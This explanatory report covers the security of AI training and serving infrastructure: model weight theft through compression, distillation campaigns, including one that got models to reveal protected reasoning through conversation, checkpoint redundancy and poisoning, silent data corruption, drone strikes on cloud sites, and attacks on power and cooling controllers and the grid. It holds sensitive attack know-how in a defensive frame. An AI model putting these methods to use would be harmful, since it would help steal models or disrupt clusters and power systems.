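In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed models more heavily than any company would for normal use. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a list of typical patterns, then corrected part of the remaining error in the same way. A thief would rebuild the approximate weights and train the model briefly to repair the damage.

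Compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 made it about 14 times smaller (the paper rounds this up to 16). After a repair step that used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the model scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression. At this compression ratio, a theft that would have taken 93 days takes less than 7.

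A larger model, with seven billion weights, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test the model's answers. Many companies already run their models at 8 or even 4 bits per weight, so a thief would gain less by compressing them.

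To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues considered a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They assumed that the attacker controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data sent to them. With the maximum values, their formula gives these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
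| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success with text alone from 0.2% to 83%. The study holds the daily chance of detection constant, though a more active thief would presumably be easier to notice. The small model had also lost a noticeable part of its ability at 32-fold compression.

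The type of output matters even more than compression in this model. An operator could limit this risk by keeping the weights in an area that sends out only text and by generating images and speech on other servers.

Defenders can also train a model further to make its weights harder to compress, but when Brown and colleagues tried this, it raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. A watermark hidden in the weights was more useful because it survived further training and could show when and where a stolen copy had leaked. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

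### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can avoid the egress limit through distillation, which needs only the model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 32 billion tokens, or at most 68 gigabytes. The example service would send that much in under nine hours, so no workable egress limit would have prevented the copying.

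Limits on individual accounts also do little to stop the copying. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might reach in a few weeks. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Anthropic identified the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts on the same narrow skills.

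The September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies, including these three, and says they extracted billions of tokens from American models. It advises developers to share information about suspicious activity and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the data is worth less. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of copying could then get worse answers without knowing it.

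Brown and colleagues note that a model copied by distillation typically performs much worse than the original. The copy improves if the copier can see the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so developers now try to keep that text secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that got models to reproduce their protected reasoning. The operators did this through conversations with the models, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

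Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new measures had cut the data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricted the movement of reasoning text between accounts and added a two-stage filter to detect attempts to extract it. It also capped usage by persistent abusers, banned accounts, and began charging for blocked requests, which makes every failed attempt cost money instead of only slowing copiers down, as a rate limit does.

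Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to each request, a service with 100 million requests a day could still block nearly 100,000 by mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that legitimate users may have to pay for some of these blocked requests, and that several developers had to change their software to work with the new restrictions. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defenses will hold against new methods of copying.

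## Redundancy in hardware, checkpoints and sites

Usage limits help keep a service running when people misuse it, but not when hardware breaks or someone destroys it. Operators prepare for those losses with spare machines, saved copies and second sites. Web companies refined these methods for services in which one server can easily replace another, but a training job tolerates the loss of a server much less well.

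### Redundancy, backup and fault tolerance

Redundancy means having more of something than the system needs, such as a second network link or a standby generator, so that the spare can take over if something fails. A backup is a separate copy of data that an operator can use to restore what is missing. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its parts are broken.

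Redundancy does not guarantee that lost data can be recovered. If two disks always hold the same data, a file that someone deletes disappears from both. The previous night's backup still has the file, but users may have to wait hours while it is restored.

On a website with 1,000 servers, any server can usually answer any request. If one fails, the others each take on about 0.1% more work, so extra servers make the site more reliable. In a synchronized training job, whose accelerators wait for one another, one failure stops them all. If a single GPU fails once every G hours on average, a job on N GPUs stops about once every

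G ÷ N hours

A job therefore stops more often when it runs on more machines. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between failures for most GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or 9 to 11 years. A job on 50,000 such GPUs would stop every 1.6 to 2 hours, even if the networks, disks and software never failed.

Spare machines still help, because the operator can swap one in for the broken machine. But the job has to stop for the swap and then resume from its last checkpoint.

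### How often to save a checkpoint

A job that rarely saves loses a lot of work at each failure, while a job that saves constantly has little time left for training. Let C be the time training pauses for each save, M the mean time between failures, and T the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction C ÷ T of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it wastes T ÷ 2 of work, and the total loss is

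C ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that this loss is smallest when the two terms are equal. Solving for T gives a formula that Young published in 1974:

T = √(2 × C × M)

Meta's log from training its Llama 3 language model is a useful historical example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, so M was about 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If each save had taken one minute, the best interval would have been

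√(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes

with a loss of about 10% of the time. With the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 30 minutes. It should then save about every 8 minutes and would lose about 26%.

Faster saving reduces the loss, though only by the square root of the improvement:

| Time to save | 16,384 GPUs: best interval and loss | 100,000 GPUs: best interval and loss |
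|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 minutes, 10% | 8 minutes, 26% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes, 4% | 3 minutes, 10% |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes, 1.3% | 1 minute, 3.3% |

Young's formula leaves out the time needed to restart, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) points out. If a restart takes 10 minutes and the cluster fails every 30, restarts alone use up another third of the time. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, add the recovery time R and obtain

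T = C + √(2 × (M + R) × C + C²)

For the 100,000-GPU example, this raises the best checkpoint interval from about 8 minutes to about 10. Saving more often does not shorten the restart.

Many operators have saved far less often than the formula suggests. A checkpoint of a large model can be terabytes, and the storage network is often slower than the fabric. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, cite intervals of 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical. ByteDance keeps checkpoints in its servers' main memory and on their local disks instead of in remote storage. Each machine also sends a copy of its part of the checkpoint to another machine, in small pieces, when the fabric would otherwise be idle. This lets ByteDance save at every step using less than 0.9% of training time.

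### What the failure logs show

Operators measure their success by effective training time, the share of the elapsed time that a job spends on useful training.

| Training job | Reported failures | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs (2024) | 419 unexpected stops in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs (2025) | No separate count for this job | Up to 97% over three months |
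| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (2026) | 2.3 stops per 1,000 servers per day | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs (2026) | One every 18 minutes | 44%, estimated, if every GPU restarts |

The last two rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). On the 32,000-GPU job, hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory was the largest single source, at 23%. Faulty GPU calculations were once the top cause but fell to 7%, partly because Meta now quickly removes malfunctioning GPUs.

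At the failure rate in the third row, a 100,000-GPU job on eight-GPU servers would stop about every 50 minutes. Meta's figure is 18 minutes, which the number of machines alone can't explain. A restart at that scale took up to 10 minutes, even with spare machines ready. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs.

Finding the broken machine can take longer than replacing it, because every machine in the job appears stuck. Meta built a tool that traces which GPUs are waiting for which others. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. ByteDance looks for programs that have stopped at a different point from the rest, then removes the whole group of machines they belong to. In one case it removed six machines, and engineers needed several days of tests to establish that only two were defective.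 Wan and colleagues consider it worthwhile to remove some healthy machines, since thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the search.

Frequent stops also give operators a chance to install updates. Meta upgraded firmware and operating systems during the Llama 3 run, and this maintenance interrupted training at least once a day. ByteDance delays less urgent changes to its training code until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if nothing fails first. Operators could install security patches the same way if the patches are tested and ready when the job stops.

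### Training that continues after a failure

Meta has developed a way for its largest jobs to recover from a GPU failure without stopping every GPU. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, groups of 8,192 GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on different data. The replicas exchange gradients at the end of each step. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 continue.

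The repaired replica then has to catch up while the others keep training. It copies the latest weights from a healthy replica during one step and contributes a gradient of zero when that step ends. It then applies the same combined update as the others, so all 12 replicas hold identical models.

This reduced the complete stall from 10 minutes to about 3. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job trains at full strength for 8 minutes and with 11 of its 12 replicas for another 7, so the effective training time is

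(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The 80% figure is projected from one short full-scale test in which the engineers shut down one replica. They checked the effect on model quality with much smaller models on 256 GPUs and found no lasting difference, even when three replicas failed at once.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a more selective method, replay, in which the surviving machines recompute only the part of a step that the failure destroyed. According to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared recovery methods across different training designs on one cluster with the same failures, so operators have had little basis for choosing a method.

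### Silent data corruption

All these methods depend on detecting failures. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes it mostly to defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long use. Guo and Tomlinson add that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests.

Redundancy can make silent data corruption worse. When accelerators average their gradients, one wrong gradient affects every copy of the model, and the next checkpoint saves the damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) introduced such faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some behaved like harmless noise, while others caused brief jumps in the model's error, invalid numbers that spread through the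 calculation, or lasting changes to the weights.

Meta attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption. On the later 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion jumped above 10 million. These figures include only the errors that someone noticed, so the true rate is probably higher.

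The standard way to find a silent error is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Meta runs the same short training job several times and looks for servers whose checkpoints differ. For this to work, engineers have to switch off some optimizations that let results vary slightly between correct runs.

ByteDance searches a whole cluster for a faulty machine by rerunning a smaller version of the job on groups of machines, then regrouping them and running it again. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers first test six groups of four consecutive machines, and the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. They then regroup the machines at intervals of six, and the error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so it is the faulty one. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault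 recurs during both tests. It can miss an intermittent fault, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs responsible for one.

Repeating every calculation on other chips would catch most silent errors but roughly halve a cluster's output. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a method that needs less computation because it repeats only part of the calculation and monitors other values for abnormal growth. If either check fails, the method repeats the step before changing any weights. It caught 71% of artificial faults in one small model and 63% in another. It detected about 42% of faults that altered 10 numbers and about 82% of those that altered 100,000.

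The method raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At 20 seconds a step, that would be two or three a day, each requiring only one repeated step. But the method is most likely to miss small errors, and an attacker who flips bits can keep the changes small.

### Do machines fail independently?

Operators decide how many spares to keep by estimating how many machines will fail at once. Wan and colleagues assume that machines typically fail independently and that several rarely fail together. ByteDance calculates the chance of each possible number of failures and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For example, if each of 1,200 machines has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of 12 will fail per day, and 21 spares are enough on 99% of days.

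This is reasonable for worn-out parts but less reliable for firmware, because a cluster's machines often run the same version. Salpekar and colleagues blame a growing number of disk failures on a firmware bug that made drives stop accepting new data. Meta's automatic systems found and removed the affected servers, so the bug did not overwhelm the cluster. A bug that struck every drive on the same date would have disabled the spares too.

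Shared software creates the same risk over a wider area. ByteDance recorded 1,104 errors in three months from one of its storage systems, which many jobs can depend on at once. The company also resolved about 9% of the failures in its largest jobs by undoing recent changes to the training code. Replacing machines would not have helped, because the new ones would have run the same code.

Operators can reduce both risks by updating a few machines first and waiting before they update the rest. But during the wait, the remaining machines still have any security flaws the update was meant to fix, which is a serious drawback when attackers need only hours to exploit one.

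Failures caused by an attacker are not independent, because the attacker chooses what fails and when. Someone who could stop one server every 10 minutes would prevent a 100,000-GPU job from making any progress if each failure required a 10-minute restart of the whole job. At that rate, 21 spare servers would last three and a half hours. The attacker would need a way to reach one server after another, which a compromised management network could provide. Meta's 12 replicas would reduce the damage unless the attacker could hit all of them at once.

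### Loss of whole sites

Cloud companies protect against fires and local power cuts by spreading services over several sites. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, physically separate from the other zones but within 100 kilometers of them, according to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026). The short distance lets the zones exchange data quickly enough to act as one system.

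On March 1, 2026, during a war between Iran and a US-Israeli alliance, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone struck near a data center in Bahrain and damaged it. The attacks cut power and damaged buildings, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the UAE region's three zones went offline and that Iran confirmed it had targeted them. The Uptime Institute, a data center research organization, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

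*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that standard cloud redundancy failed because drone attacks damaged several sites at once. AWS had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, and its guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders rather than drones.

Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had exhausted every option in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

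After the first Bahrain zone was hit, AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most did so before the second zone went down. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), customers used backups where they had them. Redundancy within Bahrain did not save the data of customers who stayed, but a backup in another country would have.

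A simple calculation shows why distance matters. Suppose each of two sites has a 1% chance of destruction in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a war that destroys both, the combined risk is at least 50 times higher. Moving one site to another country greatly reduces that shared risk, but distance offers no protection against a software error that reaches every site. Chan contrasts the strikes, whose effects first appeared local, with earlier AWS software problems that caused outages worldwide.

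The destroyed sites provided general cloud services, and a training cluster would be harder to replace. A developer can keep a checkpoint abroad for the price of some disks, but a second cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs as much as the first. After a strike, the developer would still have the model but might wait a year or more to resume training. Companies reduce this risk when they split a cluster's work among several sites, as far as their security rules allow links between them. Meta's 12 replicas occupied four buildings, so the loss of one building might leave nine replicas running. However, the buildings were close together, and a larger attack could reach them all.

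Iran renewed its threats in October. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction of more than $100 billion in AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued. However, the UAE is considering splitting a planned five-gigawatt AI campus among sites across the country. That would make the campus harder to destroy in one attack, but each extra site would need its own guards and secure connections.

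### Every checkpoint is another copy

Measures that protect a model from loss can make it easier to steal by creating more copies of it. A training job that takes 20 seconds a step and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps writes almost 3,900 checkpoints in 90 days. Operators can delete most of them, but some projects keep many. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open-source project that saved 360 checkpoints of a model with 65 billion weights.

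An operator who sets an egress limit by the size of a full checkpoint would overestimate how long it takes to steal the model, because someone who only wants to run the model needs just the weights. The checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, running statistics that the training software uses to calculate the next update. Wan and colleagues put the optimizer's memory use at six times that of the weights. At that ratio, a full checkpoint of a model with a trillion two-byte weights would be about 14 terabytes, but the weights would take up only 2 terabytes, so the operator's estimate would be too high by a factor of seven.

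Fast recovery also puts copies of the model in places that are harder to guard. ByteDance's method leaves parts of the model in the main memory and on the disks of many servers. In Meta's method, a healthy GPU copies its part of the model to its server's main memory, and the recovering GPU fetches it over HTTP. Plain HTTP doesn't encrypt data or verify who is requesting it. Unless the operator adds both protections, an intruder on that network could pose as a recovering replica and request the entire model.

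The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't sufficiently address access to checkpoints or their integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and preparing specific response plans for checkpoint poisoning, in which an attacker changes a saved model so that the job resumes from the altered version.

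An ordinary checksum, a short number calculated from a file, reveals accidental damage. An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the checksum too, so the operator should sign the checksum with a key stored elsewhere. But the signature won't reveal changes that silent corruption or an attacker made to the model in GPU memory before it was saved.

For this reason, the newest checkpoint is not always the safest to restore. Saxena and colleagues find that when errors take a very long time to detect, the best interval between checkpoints is at least as long as that delay. An operator can also save often and keep some older copies. An operator that keeps only three days of checkpoints has no clean copy left if it discovers tampering 10 days after it happened.

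Rolling a 100,000-GPU job back to a 10-day-old checkpoint discards 24 million GPU-hours, worth $72 million at $3 per GPU-hour. A developer with only weak evidence of tampering would be tempted to continue without rolling back.

A reasonable compromise is to store recent and older checkpoints differently. The frequent copies in server memory can overwrite one another, since they only need to survive until the next failure. A few older ones, perhaps one a day, can go to encrypted storage where the training job can add files but not change or delete them. At least one recent copy should be kept far from the cluster, with its decryption key in a third location, so that someone who destroys the site can't also destroy the backup and a thief who takes the backup can't read it.

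## Power and cooling systems as security targets

An attacker can stop a cluster by tampering with the operational technology (OT) that runs its power and cooling. Facilities staff usually manage this equipment, and they may have little contact with the people who secure the servers.

### From the grid to the chip

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) traces the usual path of electricity through a large data center. The table adds backup generators and the controllers at each stage.

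| Stage | What it does | Controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and switchgear | Lower the voltage; disconnect faulty circuits | Protective relays and breaker settings |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Carries the load from stored energy when grid power fails | UPS controller, often with a network card |
| Backup generators | Take over in longer outages | Engine controls and transfer switches |
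| Power distribution units | Divide the power among cabinets | Monitors and, on some models, remote switches |
| Server power supplies | Convert the power to the form GPUs need | Management processor and the GPUs' own power controllers |

An intruder who controls a central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can cut power to far more GPUs than one who controls a rack-mounted unit. A central UPS typically carries 2 to 5 megawatts and a rack-mounted one 3 to 4 kilowatts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids. Both types use batteries. A third type uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts.

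Many of these controllers act automatically within milliseconds, so an attacker could change a setting and leave, and the damage would occur at the next grid disturbance. Large sites also run data center infrastructure management software, which Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, describes as a tool for tracking capacity, budgeting power and predicting the effect of new AI workloads. One stolen login to this software may give access to equipment across the site.

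### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. An Nvidia GB300 rack draws more than 120 kilowatts, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 35 kilowatts a rack. Dense clusters therefore use liquid:

1. Liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal block pressed against each chip. A valve controls the flow to each rack.
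2. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid around the racks and passes its heat to a separate building loop. Its controller sets the pump speed and temperature.
3. The building loop carries the heat to coolers outside, where fans blow air over the pipes. In hot weather, chillers may have to cool the liquid further.
4. A building management system coordinates the pumps, fans and chillers.

*Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes systems that supply racks with liquid at 40 to 50°C, which lets many sites run without chillers for much of the year. This saves energy, but warmer liquid leaves less margin before the chips overheat if something goes wrong.

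Racks also share cooling equipment. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks that share the limited pump capacity of one coolant distribution unit. With 72 GPUs in each rack, a false command to that unit could stop 432 GPUs, along with any others running the same training job.

### Operational technology and its protocols

A chiller or switchboard may run for decades with its original controller, whereas an office computer lasts a few years and receives updates every month. Facilities staff rarely patch these controllers, because an update may require a shutdown and the manufacturer may have stopped writing them. Some office security rules are also dangerous for this equipment. Locking a computer after five wrong passwords is safe in an office, but the same rule on a cooling controller could lock out a technician during a fault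 and cause an outage.

Many controllers communicate through Modbus, a protocol from 1979, or BACnet, which is common in building systems. A Modbus command to change a setting contains little more than the device's address, a code for "write", the number of a memory location and the new value. Basic Modbus has no field for a password or signature, so a controller carries out any well-formed command that reaches it. Basic BACnet has the same weakness.

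Modbus/TCP Security, from 2018, and BACnet Secure Connect, from 2019, are secure versions of the Modbus and BACnet protocols. Both use certificates and the same TLS encryption as websites. However, much of the equipment in service predates them, and some controllers lack the processing power to run them. An operator can put a gateway in front of an old controller, but the cable between the two remains unprotected. Staff also have to issue and renew certificates for every device.

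Segmentation is therefore the main protection, and it works better for OT than for the accelerator fabric. Messages between controllers are small, infrequent and predictable, so a firewall can inspect them without causing delays. Temperature readings can leave through a data diode. Remote maintenance is the weak point because outside contractors often need to send commands to the equipment.

### Demonstrated flaws and real attacks

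Security researchers have found serious flaws in data center equipment. In 2022 the security firm Armis disclosed three flaws in APC Smart-UPS devices that let an attacker take over the devices remotely and install altered firmware. In 2023 researchers at Trellix found ways to bypass the login of CyberPower's data center management software and Dataprobe's power distribution units. An attacker could have used these bypasses to switch off the connected machines. The security firm Cyble had earlier found more than 20,000 data center management systems exposed to the internet, including controls for cooling and backup power.

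These were demonstrations and scans, but criminals and states have attacked energy equipment. In December 2015, intruders in Ukrainian power companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also switched off backup power supplies in the companies' facilities, which made recovery harder. In January 2024, attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days in freezing weather.

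The Lviv attack is the closest parallel to an attack on cluster cooling, because the targeted controllers regulated pumped liquid and accepted unauthenticated commands. Neither attack involved a GPU cluster, though.

Lee also cites a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German supplier of data center power equipment, and reports that it affected a data center's power and operations. But the details she gives concern stolen account and banking data, which is weak evidence that the attackers controlled any electrical equipment.

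### How fast a cluster overheats

Published estimates of how quickly a cooling failure affects liquid-cooled servers range from under a second to about a minute. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off the liquid cooling of servers in a laboratory and found that a failure could shut down a data center in less than a minute. ASHRAE, an association of heating and cooling engineers, gives about 30 seconds before liquid-cooled servers slow themselves down. Both figures come from older servers whose chips used much less power. ASHRAE has asked for new research on chips of up to 1,000 watts.

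Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells cooling and backup power, so it has an interest in the shortest figure. A rough calculation gives a sense of the range. When the flow stops, a chip's temperature rises at about

heat produced ÷ heat capacity

If cooling fails, a 1,000-watt chip on a half-kilogram copper plate heats up by 5°C a second, because the copper takes about 200 joules to warm by 1°C. A chip that starts 40°C below its temperature limit reaches it in 8 seconds. It takes less time if heat builds up in the chip faster than the copper can absorb it, and more if liquid keeps moving through the plate for a while.

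When power fails, backup generators often need 10 seconds or more to take over. A UPS keeps the GPUs running during that time, but if the cooling pumps have stopped, this makes overheating more likely. Vertiv reports that most liquid cooling systems have no dedicated backup power. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* adds that existing resiliency standards developed around air cooling, and that liquid cooling makes the division of responsibility between facilities and IT staff less clear.

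Chips normally shut themselves down before heat damages them, so a sudden loss of cooling is more likely to cause an outage than to destroy the cluster. Vertiv cautions that nearby memory and power components may lack similar protection. A patient attacker might achieve more by raising the coolant temperature a few degrees, which would slow the chips and age them faster without setting off an obvious alarm. Sensors that report to a separate system would make such a change easier to notice.

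### Why training power swings in step

Training puts unusual stress on power equipment even when nobody interferes. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, and can fall close to its idle power while it exchanges gradients or waits for a checkpoint. The GPUs in a training job calculate and wait together, so their swings in power add up, whereas the swings of servers doing unrelated work largely even out because those servers are busy at different times.

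*EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job whose demand drops from 35 megawatts to 7. The change per GPU is

(35 − 7) million watts ÷ 50,000 = 560 watts

The frequency of these swings matters as much as their size. Like a playground swing, parts of a power grid have natural frequencies at which small, repeated pushes build up into large movements. Choukse and colleagues measured most of the variation in one job at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second (hertz), which overlaps with some of them:

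| Frequency | What can resonate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 hertz | Long lines between strong parts of the grid |
| 1 to 2.5 hertz | Generators in the same plant or in nearby plants |
| 7 to over 100 hertz | The shafts of turbines and their generators |

In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that lasted until the plant's operators took the unit out of service. The plant's own swing was only about 200 megawatts, and the oscillation did no serious harm, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job's power draw could swing much more.

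They compare three remedies. The first is software that gives idle GPUs extra calculations. Their version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and uses a lot of CPU time. The second is a hardware feature in Nvidia's GB200 that stops a GPU's power from falling below a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of normal maximum power, this used 10.5% more energy. Short peaks can still exceed the maximum by 10%, so swings of about 20% remain, which would be too much for a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

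Batteries in each rack could store energy during the pauses and release it during calculations. This wastes little energy, but the batteries cost money and take up space. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack batteries with one of the GPU methods and adding a monitoring system that can slow or disconnect machines if a dangerous frequency appears.

These remedies need protection from tampering. Customers can set the GB200's power floor from their own software, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software smoother that users turn on with a single setting. An intruder who controls a large job could turn the smoother off.

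Power caps, which limit how much power a GPU may draw, create a similar risk. Operators use them to keep racks within the capacity of their circuits. An intruder who sharply lowered the cap on one GPU could slow every other GPU in a synchronized job. Raising many caps at once might overload a circuit and trip its breaker.

### Deliberate power swings

An attacker could also rent GPUs and deliberately create power swings. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who uses stolen payment cards and false identities to get around rental limits, then runs inefficient training jobs in sync. Each job looks like ordinary, badly written training. A test GPU followed a commanded rhythm closely up to about 2 hertz and less closely up to 5.

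With permission, the researchers tried a small version on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers, making CPU nodes switch between high and low power once a second. In a laboratory about a kilometer away, they measured a matching 0.2-volt change in the supply. A tenant's program can therefore affect the grid outside the building, although a change that small is harmless.

The evidence of harm comes from simulations. In a standard model of a 16-generator grid, a swing of about 5 megawatts pushed one stabilizing control on a vulnerable generator to its limit, and a 70-megawatt swing did the same to another. At 560 watts per GPU, an attacker would need about 9,000 GPUs for the smaller swing and 125,000 for the larger, costing roughly $27,000 and $375,000 an hour at $3 per GPU-hour. The simulated grid remained stable, but Alexakis and colleagues warn that sustained oscillations could force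 generators to disconnect.

Accidental power swings are easier to find than deliberate ones. Alexakis and colleagues cite sustained oscillations from a data center on the network of Dominion Energy, Virginia's main electricity company. They also calculated that three unrelated jobs with 40% of a site's demand could make its total power vary by 29%. They propose that the operator slow some jobs slightly and stagger their start times, so that one job's peak falls in another's pause. This defense works against both accidents and attacks.

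Ji and colleagues studied much faster changes, up to 6,000 hertz. In their model of a 1-megawatt local network that got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels, 1,000 GPUs working together made the system unstable. They tested GPUs and solar inverters in the laboratory, but the widespread blackouts they describe occurred only in simulation. Alexakis and colleagues doubt that such fast changes would travel far, because a data center's power equipment absorbs most of them.

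### When data centers leave the grid together

On July 10, 2024, a failed component on a transmission line in Virginia caused six short faults in 82 seconds, as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid, and NERC found that the data centers' own equipment had disconnected all of it.

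A battery-backed UPS normally returns to grid power soon after a voltage dip. But many sites had a control that counted dips and typically switched the site to backup power after three in a minute, where it stayed until someone reconnected it by hand. Most of the load that stayed off the grid, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected at the third dip and took hours to return.

When a grid suddenly loses customers, its generators produce too much power, and frequency and voltage rise. If they rise too far, other equipment disconnects to protect itself. In 2024 the frequency rose to only 60.047 hertz from the normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage by hand.

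A larger loss followed on July 22, 2026, after a fault on one line in Ashburn, Virginia. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts it at 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. PJM reported no effect on the main grid's reliability. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity, says the sites react together because companies copied the same cautious settings from campus to campus.

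Regulators have moved from advice toward binding rules. NERC issued an alert in September 2025 and a stronger one on May 4, 2026, which listed seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The May alert was the third at this level in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that companies had to answer NERC's questions but faced no penalty for skipping the actions.

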